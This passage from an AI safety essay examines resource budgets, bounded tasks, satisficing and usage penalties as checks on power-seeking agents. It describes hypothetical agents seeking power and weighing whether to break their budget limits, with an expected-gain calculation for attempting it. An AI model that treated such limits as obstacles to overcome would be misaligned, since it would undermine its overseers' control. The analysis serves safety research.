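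Tarsney finds that the thesis that AI agents will seek power predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. For example, a charger that gives a robot access to every room is at least as good as any other, whatever the robot's goal. This suggests that resource budgets could weaken the argument, because an agent whose budget keeps absolute power out of reach will more often face choices that are hard to predict from the usefulness of power alone. The agent may still seek resources, but predicting which ones would require knowing its goal.

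### Budgets as a safety measure

Benson-Tilsen and Soares see two ways to avoid dangerous resource-seeking. Designers can give agents goals that take proper account of people, or avoid building powerful agents that maximise a goal without restraint. Researchers have explored the second approach under the names "limited optimization" and "domesticity".

Combining a bounded task with a hard budget can remove an agent's reason to seek more resources. If a delivery takes at most 15 units of energy and a robot has 15, more energy will not help it make that delivery, but a robot that aims to make as many deliveries as possible can always use more. A small budget also discourages plans that use resources now for a benefit much later. As long as the agent cannot exceed it, the budget also limits how much damage the agent can do by mistake, whatever its goal turns out to be.

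The main objection is that a resource budget may not hold against an agent that gains by overcoming it, even if it withstands accidents. Omohundro warns that a capable agent will treat a barrier to its goal as a problem to solve. He was writing about barriers to self-improvement, but the reasoning applies equally to a cap on energy or money.

If an agent would gain $G$ by exceeding its budget, and an attempt would succeed with probability $p$, the expected gain from trying is $pG$. An agent with a 1% chance of gaining 100 points should try if that means giving up less than 1 point. With the same 1% chance of gaining only half a point, it should try only if that means giving up less than 0.005 points. Secure limits reduce $p$, and bounded tasks reduce $G$. Designers need both, because $p$ may rise as agents become more capable.

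Bounded tasks do not always reduce $G$ to zero. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of finishing its task within its budget and could raise this to 99.9% with more resources. If it maximises its chance of success, it has a reason to acquire them. In 1956, Herbert Simon suggested designing agents that "satisfice", accepting any plan that passes a set threshold. If the agent in this example accepted any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, it would not need more resources. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that satisficing is safe, because a harmful plan can pass the threshold too.

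A small penalty for resource use would help here. In the same example, the extra resources are worth 0.9% of the task's value, so a 1% penalty would make acquiring them a net loss. As with the floor in the simulated dogfights, the penalty gives the agent less reason to test the hard limit, and the limit still constrains the agent if the penalty is too small.

Designers also have to decide which resources to limit. Omohundro expects agents to divide resources among their parts so that an extra unit would add equally to their goals in any part. A similar trade-off applies between different resources. If a robot has little energy but unlimited time, slow plans become more attractive, and if it has little time but unlimited energy, fast and forceful plans do. A cap on one resource therefore gives the agent more reason to acquire the others.

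None of these proposals has been tested in the controlled way that competitive training would allow. Researchers could train one group of agents on a bounded task, which they can finish on one battery charge, and another on an open-ended task, which rewards every extra delivery, and give half of each group a charger that takes time to use. If the argument above is right, agents with the open-ended task should charge often and those with the bounded task rarely. If agents with the bounded task charged just as often, limiting the task would be doing little to reduce their demand for energy.
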